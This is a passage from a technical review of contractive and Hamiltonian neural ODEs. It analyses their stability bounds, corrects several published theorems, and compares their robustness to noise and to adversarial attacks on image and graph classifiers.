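Conserving energy often keeps each solution within a bounded region, and it is tempting to conclude that perturbations stay small as well. Take the energy H = (q² + 100p²)/2, which gives

dq/dt = 100p, dp/dt = −q.

Every solution travels around an ellipse, and the origin is Lyapunov stable. But a perturbation of (0, 1) grows to (10, 0), ten times its original size, after 0.157 units of time. It then shrinks and grows periodically, and at T = 1 it is 5.5 times its original size.

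The energy in this example has constant curvature, so the amplification never exceeds 10. With a less regular energy, there may be no limit. Galimberti and colleagues study dz/dt = εJ tanh(z) in the plane, where every solution is periodic but solutions with more energy take longer to complete an orbit. Two solutions that start very close together on different orbits gradually fall out of step until they are on opposite sides of their orbits. The distance between them grows roughly in proportion to time, much more slowly than exponential growth, but a deep enough network can amplify a perturbation by any factor. Their example corrects *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (2021), which had concluded from the stability of the dynamics that gradients in such networks neither vanish nor explode.

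For a network of fixed depth, Galimberti and colleagues bound the growth. For an n-dimensional state and an activation function with slope at most 1, as tanh has, the bound is

‖M‖ ≤ √n exp(√n ‖K‖² ‖J‖ T),

with the largest values of ‖K‖ and ‖J‖ over time. They use it to justify a training penalty on the sizes of K and J. As a robustness guarantee it is useless in high dimensions. With n = 1,000 and everything else equal to 1, it allows growth by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

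The logarithmic norm does much better. The eigenvalues of G lie between 0 and ‖K‖², and the symmetric part of JG can then have no eigenvalue above ‖J‖‖K‖²/2. So

‖M‖ ≤ exp(‖J‖ ‖K‖² T/2),

which is about 1.65 for the same values, in any number of dimensions. An undamped Hamiltonian network with limited weights can therefore have a reasonable certificate, even though its flow never contracts.

### The argument for conserving energy

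Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023) question whether a robust network should contract. In *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, they argue that the usual kind of stability can make a classifier worse, and that conserving energy is better. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, for example the papers in a citation network by topic. Each node has features and exchanges information with its neighbours. Several earlier designs model this exchange as diffusion, like heat spreading through a metal plate. If all solutions converge to a single equilibrium, the features of all nodes converge too, regardless of class.

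They illustrate the danger with the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −5y. Suppose the point (0, 1) belongs to class 1 and the classifier assigns class 1 to every state with y > x. Without the flow, the point must move sideways by 1 to change the prediction. After time T, a sideways perturbation δ shrinks to δ exp(−T), but the point's height shrinks to exp(−5T). An initial perturbation of exp(−4T) is then enough to change the prediction, which is 0.018 at T = 1 and 0.0003 at T = 2.

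Zhao and colleagues direct the example at Lyapunov stability, but it applies equally to contraction because this system is also contractive, with rate 1. The objection depends on the boundary staying fixed while the flow flattens the data. A trained output layer can undo the flow, here by tilting the boundary to y = exp(−4T) x. Still, the example shows a real danger, since contraction can shrink the differences between classes faster than it shrinks perturbations.

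Their alternative, HANG, uses a linear input layer to give each node a feature vector q and a momentum vector p. These evolve by Hamilton's equations, with a small graph network computing the energy, and the classifier uses only q at time T. In a variant, HANG-quad, the energy is a quadratic function of p plus a learned function of q. By a theorem of Lagrange and Dirichlet, a strict local minimum of the learned function is then a Lyapunov stable equilibrium. The learned function includes a sine so that it can have many such minima, instead of one that attracts every class.

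They also claim that the features in HANG stay bounded, arguing that the energy would otherwise become infinite. But the energy network passes its values through tanh, whose output stays between -1 and 1, so the energy remains finite however large the features grow. Conserving energy therefore doesn't alone keep the features bounded in this design.

Zhao and colleagues tested the networks against injection and poisoning attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker adds nodes to the graph at test time and chooses their connections and features. The table includes two injection attacks, one based on PGD and another called TDGIA. In Metattack, a poisoning attack, the attacker changes a share of the graph's edges before training. GCN is a standard graph convolutional network, and GRAND is a diffusion network with the kind of stability that Zhao and colleagues criticise.

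| Data and attack | GCN | GRAND | HANG | HANG-quad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, no attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% |
| Cora, PGD injection | 35.8% | 39.7% | 78.4% | 79.1% |
| Coauthor CS, no attack | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| Coauthor CS, TDGIA injection | 3.6% | 5.1% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Pubmed, no attack | 88.5% | 88.4% | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| Pubmed, PGD injection | 39.0% | 44.6% | 81.8% | 87.7% |
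| Polblogs, no attack | 95.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Polblogs, 25% of edges changed | 49.2% | 67.7% | 65.8% | 86.9% |

The gains under injection are very large, and GRAND's stability gives it little protection. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, HANG does slightly worse than GRAND at the highest attack strength, and only HANG-quad does well. With 5% of the edges changed, HANG scores 80.2%, compared with 94.4% for HANG-quad and 93.3% for Pro-GNN, an existing defence. So energy conservation alone didn't protect against poisoning.

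These attacks were all black-box, meaning the attacker built the altered graph using a substitute model and then tested it on the target network. An unusual architecture has an advantage here because an attack designed for a different model may not transfer to it. The near-perfect scores on Coauthor CS could therefore reflect real robustness, poor transfer or both. Zhao and colleagues put their white-box attacks, which use the target network itself, in an appendix.

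There are also good reasons to doubt that the argument carries over to images. An attack on a graph changes the connections between nodes, which are part of the differential equation, whereas an attack on an image changes only the initial state. Collapse is also a more natural problem for graphs, since diffusion repeatedly averages each node with its neighbours, many of which belong to other classes. Each image evolves separately, and nothing makes it approach images of other classes unless the dynamics are contractive, so the objection does apply to contractive image classifiers that run for too long. The closest test of conservation on images comes from SONet, a neural ODE with skew-symmetric dynamics, whose apparent robustness may come from gradient masking.

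### Adding damping

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *On Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, the preprint of their paper on Hamiltonian networks, add friction to make the dynamics contract. They replace J with J − γI, where γ is a positive number:

dz/dt = (J − γI) ∇H(z, t).

The J part still moves the state along a surface of constant energy, and the new part moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. With fixed weights, the energy now falls at the rate γ‖∇H‖².

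Damping can't draw two states together where the energy is flat, because the gradient is then the same at both. Tanh levels off for large inputs, so the energy that Galimberti and colleagues use has regions that are almost flat. Zakwan and colleagues therefore add a quadratic bowl to the energy, which gives the gradient

∇H = Kᵀ tanh(Kz + b) + (LᵀL + κI)z.

L is another trainable matrix and κ is a small positive constant. All the curvatures of the energy, which are the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives G, now lie between two positive numbers:

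- c₁ = κ + the smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL over all times
- c₂ = κ + the largest value over time of ‖L‖² + ‖K‖²

Is any amount of damping enough? It isn't, because motion around an energy surface with unequal curvatures stretches some perturbations, as in the example with curvatures 1 and 100. The damping has to outpace this stretching. Theorem 1 in the preprint defines α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁) and proves that the dynamics are contractive if, for some ε > 0 with α² + ε < 1,

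γ² ≥ ‖J‖² (α² + ε)/(1 − α² − ε).

As ε approaches zero, this becomes the simpler condition

γ > ‖J‖ (c₂ − c₁)/(2√(c₁c₂)).

For the curvatures 1 and 100, with ‖J‖ = 1, γ must be above 4.95.

Zakwan and colleagues prove the theorem by rearranging the condition on γ into a matrix inequality and applying an earlier result on Hamiltonian systems with damping. The same threshold follows directly from the logarithmic norm. Write G = βI + X, where β = (c₁ + c₂)/2 is the average of the two limits. The remainder X can stretch a vector by at most μ = (c₂ − c₁)/2. For a perturbation e of length 1, the instantaneous growth rate is

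eᵀ(J − γI)Ge = −βγ + eᵀ(J − γI)Xe,

because eᵀJe = 0. The vectors Je and γe are at right angles, so the last term is at most μ√(γ² + ‖J‖²). Distances therefore shrink at a rate of at least

c = βγ − μ√(γ² + ‖J‖²),

and c is positive exactly when γ exceeds the threshold.

This result is stronger than the paper's loose definition of contraction requires, because the bound holds from the start in ordinary Euclidean distance, with no constant C in front of the exponential. It can't be improved without further information about the energy, since a two-dimensional system with curvatures c₁ and c₂ reaches it.

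The threshold depends on the weights, which change during training, so Zakwan and colleagues recompute γ at every iteration. They compute the loss with the current γ, update the weights by gradient descent, calculate c₁ and c₂ for the new weights, and set γ from the theorem. Training doesn't choose γ directly, but if training enlarges K, the damping increases too.

### How much contraction the condition guarantees

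For the MNIST experiments, Zakwan and colleagues set L = 0 and κ = 0.0004, so that all the networks had a similar number of parameters. If J and K have norm 1, then c₁ = 0.0004, c₂ = 1.0004, and γ must be at least about 25. This minimum is roughly proportional to ‖K‖, so a K of norm 2 would require a γ of about 50.

The guarantee at that level of damping is very weak. The table gives the largest factor by which the flow could multiply a distance over T = 4, which is eight layers at the MNIST experiments' step size of 0.5.

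| Damping γ | Bound on the change in distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 |

At γ = 35, the flow is contractive, but the guaranteed shrinkage is only about 3%, so its certificate is practically the same as that of a non-expansive flow. Most of the benefit comes well before the threshold. Raising γ from 0 to 5 improves the bound by a factor of 6.1, while raising it from 5 to 35 improves it by a factor of only 1.24.

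The guarantee is weak because κ is tiny. For large γ, the rate is about κγ, because perturbations shrink slowest in the direction where the energy is flattest. With κ = 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 1.5, and γ = 3 would guarantee that perturbations shrink by 58% over the same time. A larger κ also pulls every state more strongly towards the origin, so it might reduce accuracy.

The paper doesn't report the trained γ or the norm of K for MNIST, so the guarantee for the tested networks is unknown. These bounds also apply to the differential equation, while the network's layers are forward Euler steps, which can lose the guarantee when the damping is strong.

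At γ = 25, the network is hardly Hamiltonian. If J preserves lengths, as it does in the experiments, the state moves within about 2.3 degrees of the direction of steepest descent. Without J, the dynamics would be pure gradient descent on a convex energy, which Ehrhardt and colleagues point out is already non-expansive. With the κ term, the dynamics would contract at a rate of at least κγ for any positive γ, so there would be no threshold. At γ = 35, including J halves the guaranteed rate, from 0.014 to 0.007. J might allow the network to represent more functions, but Zakwan and colleagues don't compare their network with one without J.

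The preprint's Theorem 2 concerns training. It gives both an upper and a lower limit on the norm of the sensitivity matrix:

exp(−ρT) ≤ ‖M‖ ≤ 1,

where ρ is the guaranteed contraction rate. The upper limit follows from contraction and means that gradients can't explode. The lower limit is false. Its proof takes an upper bound on ‖M‖, evaluates it at the two ends of the time interval, and treats one of the values as a lower bound. For a counterexample, let K be the identity matrix and b = 0. A state at the origin stays there, the curvature at the origin is about 1 in every direction, and nearby perturbations shrink like exp(−γt). At γ = 35 and T = 4, ‖M‖ is below 10⁻⁶⁰, while the theorem puts it above 0.97. Gradients in a damped network can therefore vanish, which is the problem that Hamiltonian networks were designed to avoid.

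A guaranteed rate describes only the worst case, and a trained network can contract much more strongly. In one experiment, Zakwan and colleagues trained a 16-layer network to separate two rings of points. They set ε = 10⁻⁹, which guarantees almost no contraction if γ is at the theorem's minimum. The norm of the sensitivity matrix fell as low as 0.32 during training, so at that point every small perturbation shrank by at least 68%. The network still had a test accuracy of 99.1%.

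### Tests in the plane and on noisy digits

Zakwan and colleagues first compared their network with an ordinary neural ODE on two sets of points in the plane. Both networks had a linear output layer and classified all the training points correctly. The ordinary network's boundary passed close to some of the points, and its flow carried part of a small disc around them across the boundary. The contractive network's boundary stayed further away, and the discs kept their size or shrank. Robustness depends on this distance to the boundary, but the difference comes from a single toy problem, and a boundary can move for many reasons when the architecture changes.

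In the larger experiment, Zakwan and colleagues used MNIST to compare a ResNet, the undamped Hamiltonian network of Galimberti and colleagues, and their own contractive network. They trained the networks on clean digits and tested them on noisy ones. Each network had a convolutional input layer, a stack of layers of one type, and a softmax output layer. The table gives the accuracy on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise of variance 0.05, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

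| Layers | ResNet, clean | Undamped, clean | Contractive, clean | ResNet, noisy | Undamped, noisy | Contractive, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 15.2% | 66.1% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 49.7% | 21.2% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 91.9% | 57.1% | 27.1% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 94.9% | 88.8% | 29.7% | 56.3% | 86.1% |

The contractive network does best on noisy images at every depth, by a wide margin from four layers on. At eight layers, noise lowers its accuracy by less than 3 points and the ResNet's by more than 68. Zakwan and colleagues also tested stronger Gaussian noise and two levels of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The contractive network is the most accurate in 15 of the 16 noisy comparisons. The exception is at two layers with 20% of pixels corrupted, where the undamped network reaches 54.1% and the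 contractive network 41.5%.

Clean accuracy drops considerably, and the drop grows with depth. Accuracy on the training images also falls, from 98.3% at two layers to 89.7% at eight, so the deeper networks are separating the classes less well rather than overfitting. Zhao and colleagues' objection predicts this for contractive dynamics, and Zakwan and colleagues themselves warn that all solutions converge and that the rate and the time T must be chosen to balance robustness against accuracy.

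The experiment also tests whether conserving energy helps on images. The undamped network has no consistent advantage over the ResNet on noisy digits, beating it at two and eight layers but losing to it at four and six.

### What could explain the gain

A guaranteed shrinkage of around 3% can't explain a lead of 56 points over the ResNet at eight layers. The most direct alternative explanation is that the trained networks contracted far more than the theorem guarantees, as the network for the two rings did. In the differential equation with γ = 25 and T = 4, a perturbation along a direction where the energy has a curvature of only 0.03 shrinks by a factor of about 20. If the Euler steps follow the equation closely enough, strong damping would remove variation in most directions and keep it in the flattest ones, so noise spread over all directions would lose most of its size. The decline in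 clean accuracy fits this explanation, since the damping would also remove some of the information about the digit. Measuring the sensitivity matrix on MNIST would test the explanation directly, but Zakwan and colleagues report those measurements only for the rings.

The comparison networks may also be unusually fragile. Their accuracy on noisy images changes by 40 points or more as the depth changes, with no clear trend. Zakwan and colleagues averaged the results over ten noisy copies of the test set, which averages out the randomness of the noise but not of training. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so it is hard to know how much of any single gap would remain after retraining.

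The effect of stronger noise is also odd. The six-layer ResNet's accuracy drops from 97.2% to 57.1% with noise of variance 0.05, but only to 50.7% with four times that variance. If the size of the noise were the main problem, the increase in variance should have lowered accuracy much more. The networks may instead be failing because of something that any noise changes, such as the black background of MNIST digits, where the pixels are exactly zero in all the training images. If so, training with a little noise might remove much of the ResNet's disadvantage.

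Finally, the contractive network may just be a more heavily regularised model. At eight layers, its clean accuracy is more than 9 points below the ResNet's. A fair test would increase the ResNet's weight penalty until its clean accuracy also fell to about 89%, then compare the two on noisy images. Setting J to zero while keeping the damping would also show whether the Hamiltonian structure contributes anything.

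Zakwan and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, leaving even FGSM to future work, so these results don't directly measure adversarial robustness. The noise in their mildest Gaussian test is large, with a typical l2 norm of about 6.3 before any clipping, but its direction is random. A network that filters out most directions could do very well on this test and still be vulnerable to a much smaller perturbation along a direction it keeps.

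The design is also tied to one form of dynamics, because the theorem requires a layer built from the gradient of an energy whose curvature has known upper and lower limits. Zakwan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that extending the design to other neural ODEs, including convolutional ones, is not straightforward.

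## Making other neural ODEs contractive through their weights

The damped Hamiltonian network owes its contraction to a special kind of layer. Most neural ODEs use a simpler one,

dz/dt = σ(Az + b),

where A is a weight matrix, b is a bias vector and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. To make this equation contractive, a designer has to restrict A. Zakwan and colleagues do this in their 2025 paper by adding a penalty to the training loss, while a group led from the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy edits A directly.

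### Why the weight matrix alone doesn't settle it

The Jacobian of σ(Az + b) is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at each unit. The slopes depend on the state, so D changes along every solution. The flow contracts at rate c if, for every D that can occur, all eigenvalues of the symmetric part of DA are at most −c.

It would be much easier to check only A. Take

A = [[−0.01, −1], [1, −0.01]].

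Both eigenvalues of its symmetric part are −0.01, so when all the slopes equal 1, perturbations rotate and slowly shrink. Now suppose that the first unit has a slope of 0.1 and the second a slope of 1. Then

DA = [[−0.001, −0.1], [1, −0.01]],

and the eigenvalues of its symmetric part are about +0.44 and −0.46. If the units keep these slopes until time 1, some perturbations grow by 53%. The weights −1 and 1 cancel in the symmetric part of A, but unequal slopes destroy the cancellation.

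Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) analyse matrices of this kind in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*. The symmetric part of [[a₁, k], [−k, a₂]] doesn't depend on k, but the range of slopes for which the flow is contractive shrinks to nothing as k grows. In the example above, the slopes would have to stay between about 0.98 and 1, so σ would have to be almost linear. They also reject the weaker requirement that the eigenvalues of DA have negative real parts for every D, which doesn't guarantee even asymptotic stability because D varies over time.

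The test is hardest to pass when slopes are near zero. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero, so its slope is 0 or 1. If one unit has slope 1 and all the others have slope 0, any weight that the active unit gives to another unit produces a positive eigenvalue. So only a diagonal A passes the test for every D, and with a diagonal A the units don't interact. Both groups therefore use smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU, whose slope stays between 0.1 and 1.

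### Penalising violations of the condition

Zakwan and colleagues first propose a penalty that works for any neural ODE. For every training image and at every Euler step, they compute the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian plus its transpose and penalize any amount by which it exceeds −ρ. This takes a lot of computation because the Jacobian is large. Their MNIST network has a state with over 5,000 entries, so its Jacobian has over 25 million.

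For dz/dt = σ(Az + b), they derive a cheaper condition from Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has only negative eigenvalues if every diagonal entry is negative and outweighs the rest of its row. Applying this to DA plus its transpose, with the least favourable slope assumed at every place, gives

2m|Aᵢᵢ| > ρ + Σ (|Aᵢⱼ| + |Aⱼᵢ|),

where Aᵢᵢ is negative, the slopes lie between m and 1, and the sum runs over all j ≠ i. If every row satisfies this, the flow contracts at a rate of at least ρ/2. The penalty adds up the amounts by which the rows fall short.

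The condition guarantees contraction but is much stricter than necessary. In the two-unit example with m = 0.1, it requires diagonal entries below −10 for any contraction, while an exact calculation gives a threshold of about −1.42. The condition is this strict because Gershgorin's theorem does not account for the partial cancellation between the two off-diagonal weights, and because the condition allows the same unit to have a slope of 0.1 in one term and 1 in another.

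In a convolutional network, A is a huge matrix that repeats the same few filter weights. A channel's diagonal entries all equal the centre weight of the filter from that channel to itself. The absolute values in a row add up to at most the total absolute weight of all the filters leading into the channel, and the same holds for a column and the filters leading out. One inequality per channel can therefore replace one per unit. The MNIST network has eight channels, so it needs only eight conditions instead of over 5,000.

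The experiments use ρ = 2 and m = 0.1, so each centre weight must be below −10 by at least five times the total magnitude of the other weights into and out of its channel. Under this condition, each pixel of each channel mostly decays, with little influence from its neighbours.

### Ten training runs on two datasets

Zakwan and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each network had a single convolution as its input layer, a convolutional ODE that ran for ten Euler steps to T = 0.1, and a linear output layer. They trained every network ten times from different random starting weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy, in per cent, over the ten runs.

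| Test images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, penalised | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 65 ± 23 | 94 ± 4 | 75 ± 4 | 85 ± 1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 37 ± 16 | 62 ± 12 | 35 ± 4 | 55 ± 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 30% of pixels | 42 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 38 ± 5 | 42 ± 5 |
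| FGSM, 0.03 | 42 ± 9 | 68 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 28 ± 2 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 91 ± 3 | 95 ± 0.4 | 62 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 63 ± 12 | 86 ± 2 | 29 ± 1 | 47 ± 3 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

This is better evidence than the 2022 experiments with the damped Hamiltonian network because the tests use real attacks and repeated training, and clean accuracy does not fall. At a PGD limit of 0.03, accuracy rises by 30 points on MNIST and 15 on Fashion-MNIST, and both gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Larger filters in the ODE give similar results under attack. Zakwan and colleagues also ran a transfer test to check for gradient masking.

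The attacks are weak, though. The usual l-infinity limit on MNIST is 0.3, which Yan and colleagues used, but the largest limit Zakwan and colleagues tested is 0.03, or less than eight grey levels. Even at that limit, the penalised network loses a third of its accuracy. Zakwan and colleagues also don't state how many steps PGD took.

### What the penalty guarantees

The penalty discourages violations of the condition but doesn't guarantee that a trained network satisfies it, because training can leave some violations in place if they lower the classification loss. Zakwan and colleagues don't report whether their trained networks satisfy the condition, though they could easily prove it by checking eight inequalities on the weights. They also describe how to enforce the condition, by lowering each diagonal entry of A until its row complies, but they use the penalty in their experiments.

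If the networks did comply, the flow with ρ = 2 and T = 0.1 would multiply distances by at most exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The paper's own definition, which overstates the rate by a factor of two, gives 0.82. Neither factor is nearly small enough to explain the results. Because the input layer is linear, shrinking every perturbation by 10% would have the same effect as reducing the attack from 0.03 to 0.027. By interpolation between the ordinary network's results on MNIST, this would raise its accuracy from 36% to about 44%, and a factor of 0.82 would raise it to about 51%. To reach 66%, the flow would have to shrink perturbations by more than a third without shrinking the differences between digits.

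The guaranteed rate also hardly affects the results. Zakwan and colleagues varied ρ from 0.1 to 15 on MNIST and found no large change in accuracy on clean, noisy or FGSM images. In a network that met the condition, the guaranteed contraction factor would have fallen from 0.995 to 0.47 over that range. They see this as an advantage because it makes ρ easy to choose, but if contraction at the guaranteed rate caused the robustness, a higher rate should have made a difference.

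The networks may contract much faster than the guaranteed rate, since a unit with a centre weight of −10 and a slope of 1 decays at a rate of about 10. The penalty may instead help by keeping the filter weights small, as ordinary weight decay would. Zakwan and colleagues compare it only with a network that has no penalty, so their experiments can't separate these explanations. Even a verified contraction rate would not give a certified radius, because the input and output layers are unconstrained.

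### Searching for the worst slopes

Guglielmi and colleagues look for the single D that is worst for a given A, rather than assuming the least favourable slope everywhere at once. They want the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all D with slopes between m and 1.

The logarithmic norm is a convex function of D, so it reaches its maximum when every slope is either m or 1. For a state with 64 entries, that leaves 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so nobody can check them all. Guglielmi and colleagues follow the gradient instead:

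1. Start from some D and compute the top eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, with its eigenvector v of length 1.
2. Raising the slope of unit i changes this eigenvalue at the rate vᵢ(Av)ᵢ. Raise the slopes for which this is positive and lower those for which it is negative, without leaving the range from m to 1.
3. Repeat until no permitted change increases the eigenvalue.

An outer loop uses Newton's method to find m*, the smallest minimum slope for which the flow is still non-expansive. For A = [[−2, 1], [2, −3]], m* is about 0.2. If the activation function's minimum slope is at least m*, A needs no correction. Otherwise, the algorithm subtracts a small multiple of the identity matrix from A and rechecks. Every slope is at least 0.1, so subtracting s from the diagonal lowers the logarithmic norm by at least 0.1s, and repeated corrections eventually succeed. The algorithm runs this check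 after every training step.

This search can stop at a D that is only locally the worst. Guglielmi and colleagues give a 3 × 3 example with three such stopping points, at which the logarithmic norm is 0.82, 0.88 and 1.14. Stopping at 0.82 would imply that distances grow by a factor of at most 2.3 over one unit of time, when the correct bound is 3.1. Because the search can underestimate the worst case, its result can't serve as a certificate, which needs an upper bound.

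A simple upper bound is available. Write D as its midpoint, (1 + m)/2 times the identity, plus a remainder with entries no larger than (1 − m)/2. With m = 0.1, this gives

μ(DA) ≤ 0.55 μ(A) + 0.45 ‖A‖

for every D. In the two-unit example at the start of this section, the right side is 0.44, which is exactly the worst case. It can be much too cautious for other matrices, but comparing it with the result of the search would at least show how far off the search could be.

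### The smallest change that reaches a target

Subtracting the same amount from every diagonal entry can change A more than necessary. In *Stability of neural ODEs by a control over the expansivity*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest change to A that brings the worst-case logarithmic norm down to a target δ. They measure the change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their ODE runs until T = 1, so after this change the flow stretches distances by a factor of at most exp(δ).

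The target for the worst-case logarithmic norm doesn't have to be negative. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues report in *Stability of neural ordinary differential equations*, a summary of the work, that ordinary training for image classification makes this norm positive and not small. They expect that forcing it below zero will reduce accuracy, so they aim for a moderate positive value. Although the method comes from contraction theory, it usually aims to limit expansion rather than to enforce contraction.

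The two-level algorithm writes the change as εE, where E is a matrix of Frobenius norm 1 and ε is the size of the change.

The inner level keeps ε fixed and looks for the best direction E. For the current A + εE, it finds the worst D and lists every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of D(A + εE) that exceeds δ. It then minimises half the sum of the squared excesses. Counting all of them matters, since pushing down only the top eigenvalue could leave the next one above the target. If vᵢ is the eigenvector for an eigenvalue with excess γᵢ, the gradient with respect to E is proportional to

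G = Σ γᵢ (Dvᵢ)vᵢᵀ.

The algorithm moves E against this gradient in small steps and keeps its norm at 1. After each step, it updates D by setting each slope to 1 or m according to the sign of that slope's gradient.

The outer level adjusts ε. It starts with an ε too small to remove all the excess, then increases it by Newton's method until the excess falls below a tolerance. The derivative it needs is −‖G‖, which the inner level has already computed. Because the excess is a sum of squares, it levels out as it approaches zero, so each Newton step only about halves the remaining error in ε.

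The inner problem isn't convex, so the algorithm might find a larger change than necessary, but the guarantee would still hold. However, if the search misses the worst D, the flow can expand by more than exp(δ).

De Marinis and colleagues run the algorithm once rather than at every training step. They first train an ordinary network, then correct and freeze its matrix A and retrain the other parameters, which doubles the training time. Correcting a 64 × 64 matrix takes a few seconds, and correcting a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes several minutes. Their method also extends to a two-layer ODE, whose Jacobian is D₂A₂D₁A₁.

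De Marinis and colleagues also limit the outer layers. In the second round of training, they hold the norm of the output layer at 1 and the norm of the input layer at its value after the first round. The Lipschitz constant L of the whole MNIST classifier is then at most exp(δ) times the norm of the input layer, and the output layer can't undo the stability of the flow. Brau and colleagues say that certifiable robustness needs a known Lipschitz constant and certificates large enough to be useful. De Marinis and colleagues' design comes close to meeting the first requirement, but they report no certified radii, so we can't judge whether it meets the second.

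### Accuracy under single-step attacks

Guglielmi and colleagues tested the uniform shift on MNIST with a network that reduces each image to 64 numbers, passes them through the ODE and classifies the result with a linear layer. They attacked it only with FGSM. At a perturbation limit of 0.06, the shift raised accuracy under attack from 34.3% to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.1% to 96.8%.

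At a limit of 0.03, their ordinary neural ODE kept 79.7% accuracy. Zakwan and colleagues' penalised network kept 68% under the same attack, if both papers measure pixels on the same scale. Differences in architecture and training can evidently matter more than the contraction method.

De Marinis and colleagues compared several corrections on four datasets. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the largest FGSM attack for each dataset. The "structured" network uses the equation

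dz/dt = −Aᵀσ(Az + b),

which avoids the problem of the slopes altogether. Its Jacobian is −AᵀDA, and since no slope is negative, this matrix has no positive eigenvalues for any D. The flow is therefore non-expansive for every A, with no penalty and no search. Ehrhardt and colleagues use the Euler version of this equation with ReLU as the building block of their example classifier.

| Test images | Ordinary | Smallest change | Smallest diagonal change | Uniform shift | Structured |
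|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, 0.12 | 6.2% | 46.9% | 46.7% | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.06 | 10.9% | 44.0% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 74.6% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 32.1% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| SVHN, clean | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
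| SVHN, 0.012 | 28.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 48.2% | 47.9% |

No single network combined the full clean accuracy and the best robustness shown in the two "smallest change" columns. De Marinis and colleagues chose δ by cross-validation separately for each attack size, so the network that scored 97.7% on clean digits isn't necessarily the one that scored 46.9% under attack. In practice, a defender has to choose one network without knowing the size of the attack. The validation results confirm the trade-off the researchers expected, with larger values of δ better for clean images and smaller ones better under attack.

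The last two columns better show how much a tight bound lowers accuracy. Requiring the flow to be non-expansive lowers clean accuracy by about 7 points on MNIST, 4 to 5 on Fashion-MNIST, and a point or less on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks pass the image through three convolutional layers before the ODE, and these layers can presumably do most of the processing that the restricted flow can't.

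Keeping the change to A as small as possible preserves what the first round of training learned, but it doesn't seem to be what makes the network robust. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.06, the smallest change does slightly worse than the crude uniform shift and 9 points worse than a change restricted to the diagonal, which is at least as large if the algorithm has found the true minimum.

The limits on the outer layers may be more important. Both papers tested the structured network on MNIST with FGSM at 0.06. In the 2024 paper, which didn't limit the output layer, it kept 35.7% accuracy, barely more than the ordinary network's 34.3%. In the 2025 paper it kept 74.5%, compared with 49.5% for the ordinary network. In both papers the ODE has the same form and is non-expansive. De Marinis and colleagues don't say whether they limited the structured network's output layer as they did for their own networks.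 If they did, that would be a natural explanation for the higher accuracy, because training would then have had to increase the margin relative to L. A network with limited outer layers and the original A would test this, but their tables don't include one.

All of these attacks take a single step. Besides FGSM, De Marinis and colleagues used its l2 version, which moves the image along the gradient itself, and found similar gains. They report no results for PGD or any gradient-free attack. The attacks are also small. Their limit on CIFAR-10 is only about 1.5 grey levels, compared with the common limit of 8.

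### Bounding the size of the dynamics

*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) limits the Lipschitz constant of σ(Az + b) itself. It builds the ODE from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of every vector. To construct them, it applies the Cayley transform, (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, to a skew-symmetric matrix S, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. For convolutions, this is practical only after a Fourier transform. Purohit reports that the network was the slowest of those compared.

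By Gronwall's inequality, bounding the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics limits how much distances between trajectories can grow, but doesn't guarantee that they shrink. So although Purohit draws a parallel with contraction theory, his construction doesn't make the flow contractive.

He finds no clear advantage for Ortho-ODE over TisODE, a neural ODE that Yan and colleagues trained to reach a steady state. On MNIST under PGD attacks of size 0.3, accuracy was 11.6% for Ortho-ODE, 13.7% for TisODE and 13.0% for an ordinary neural ODE.

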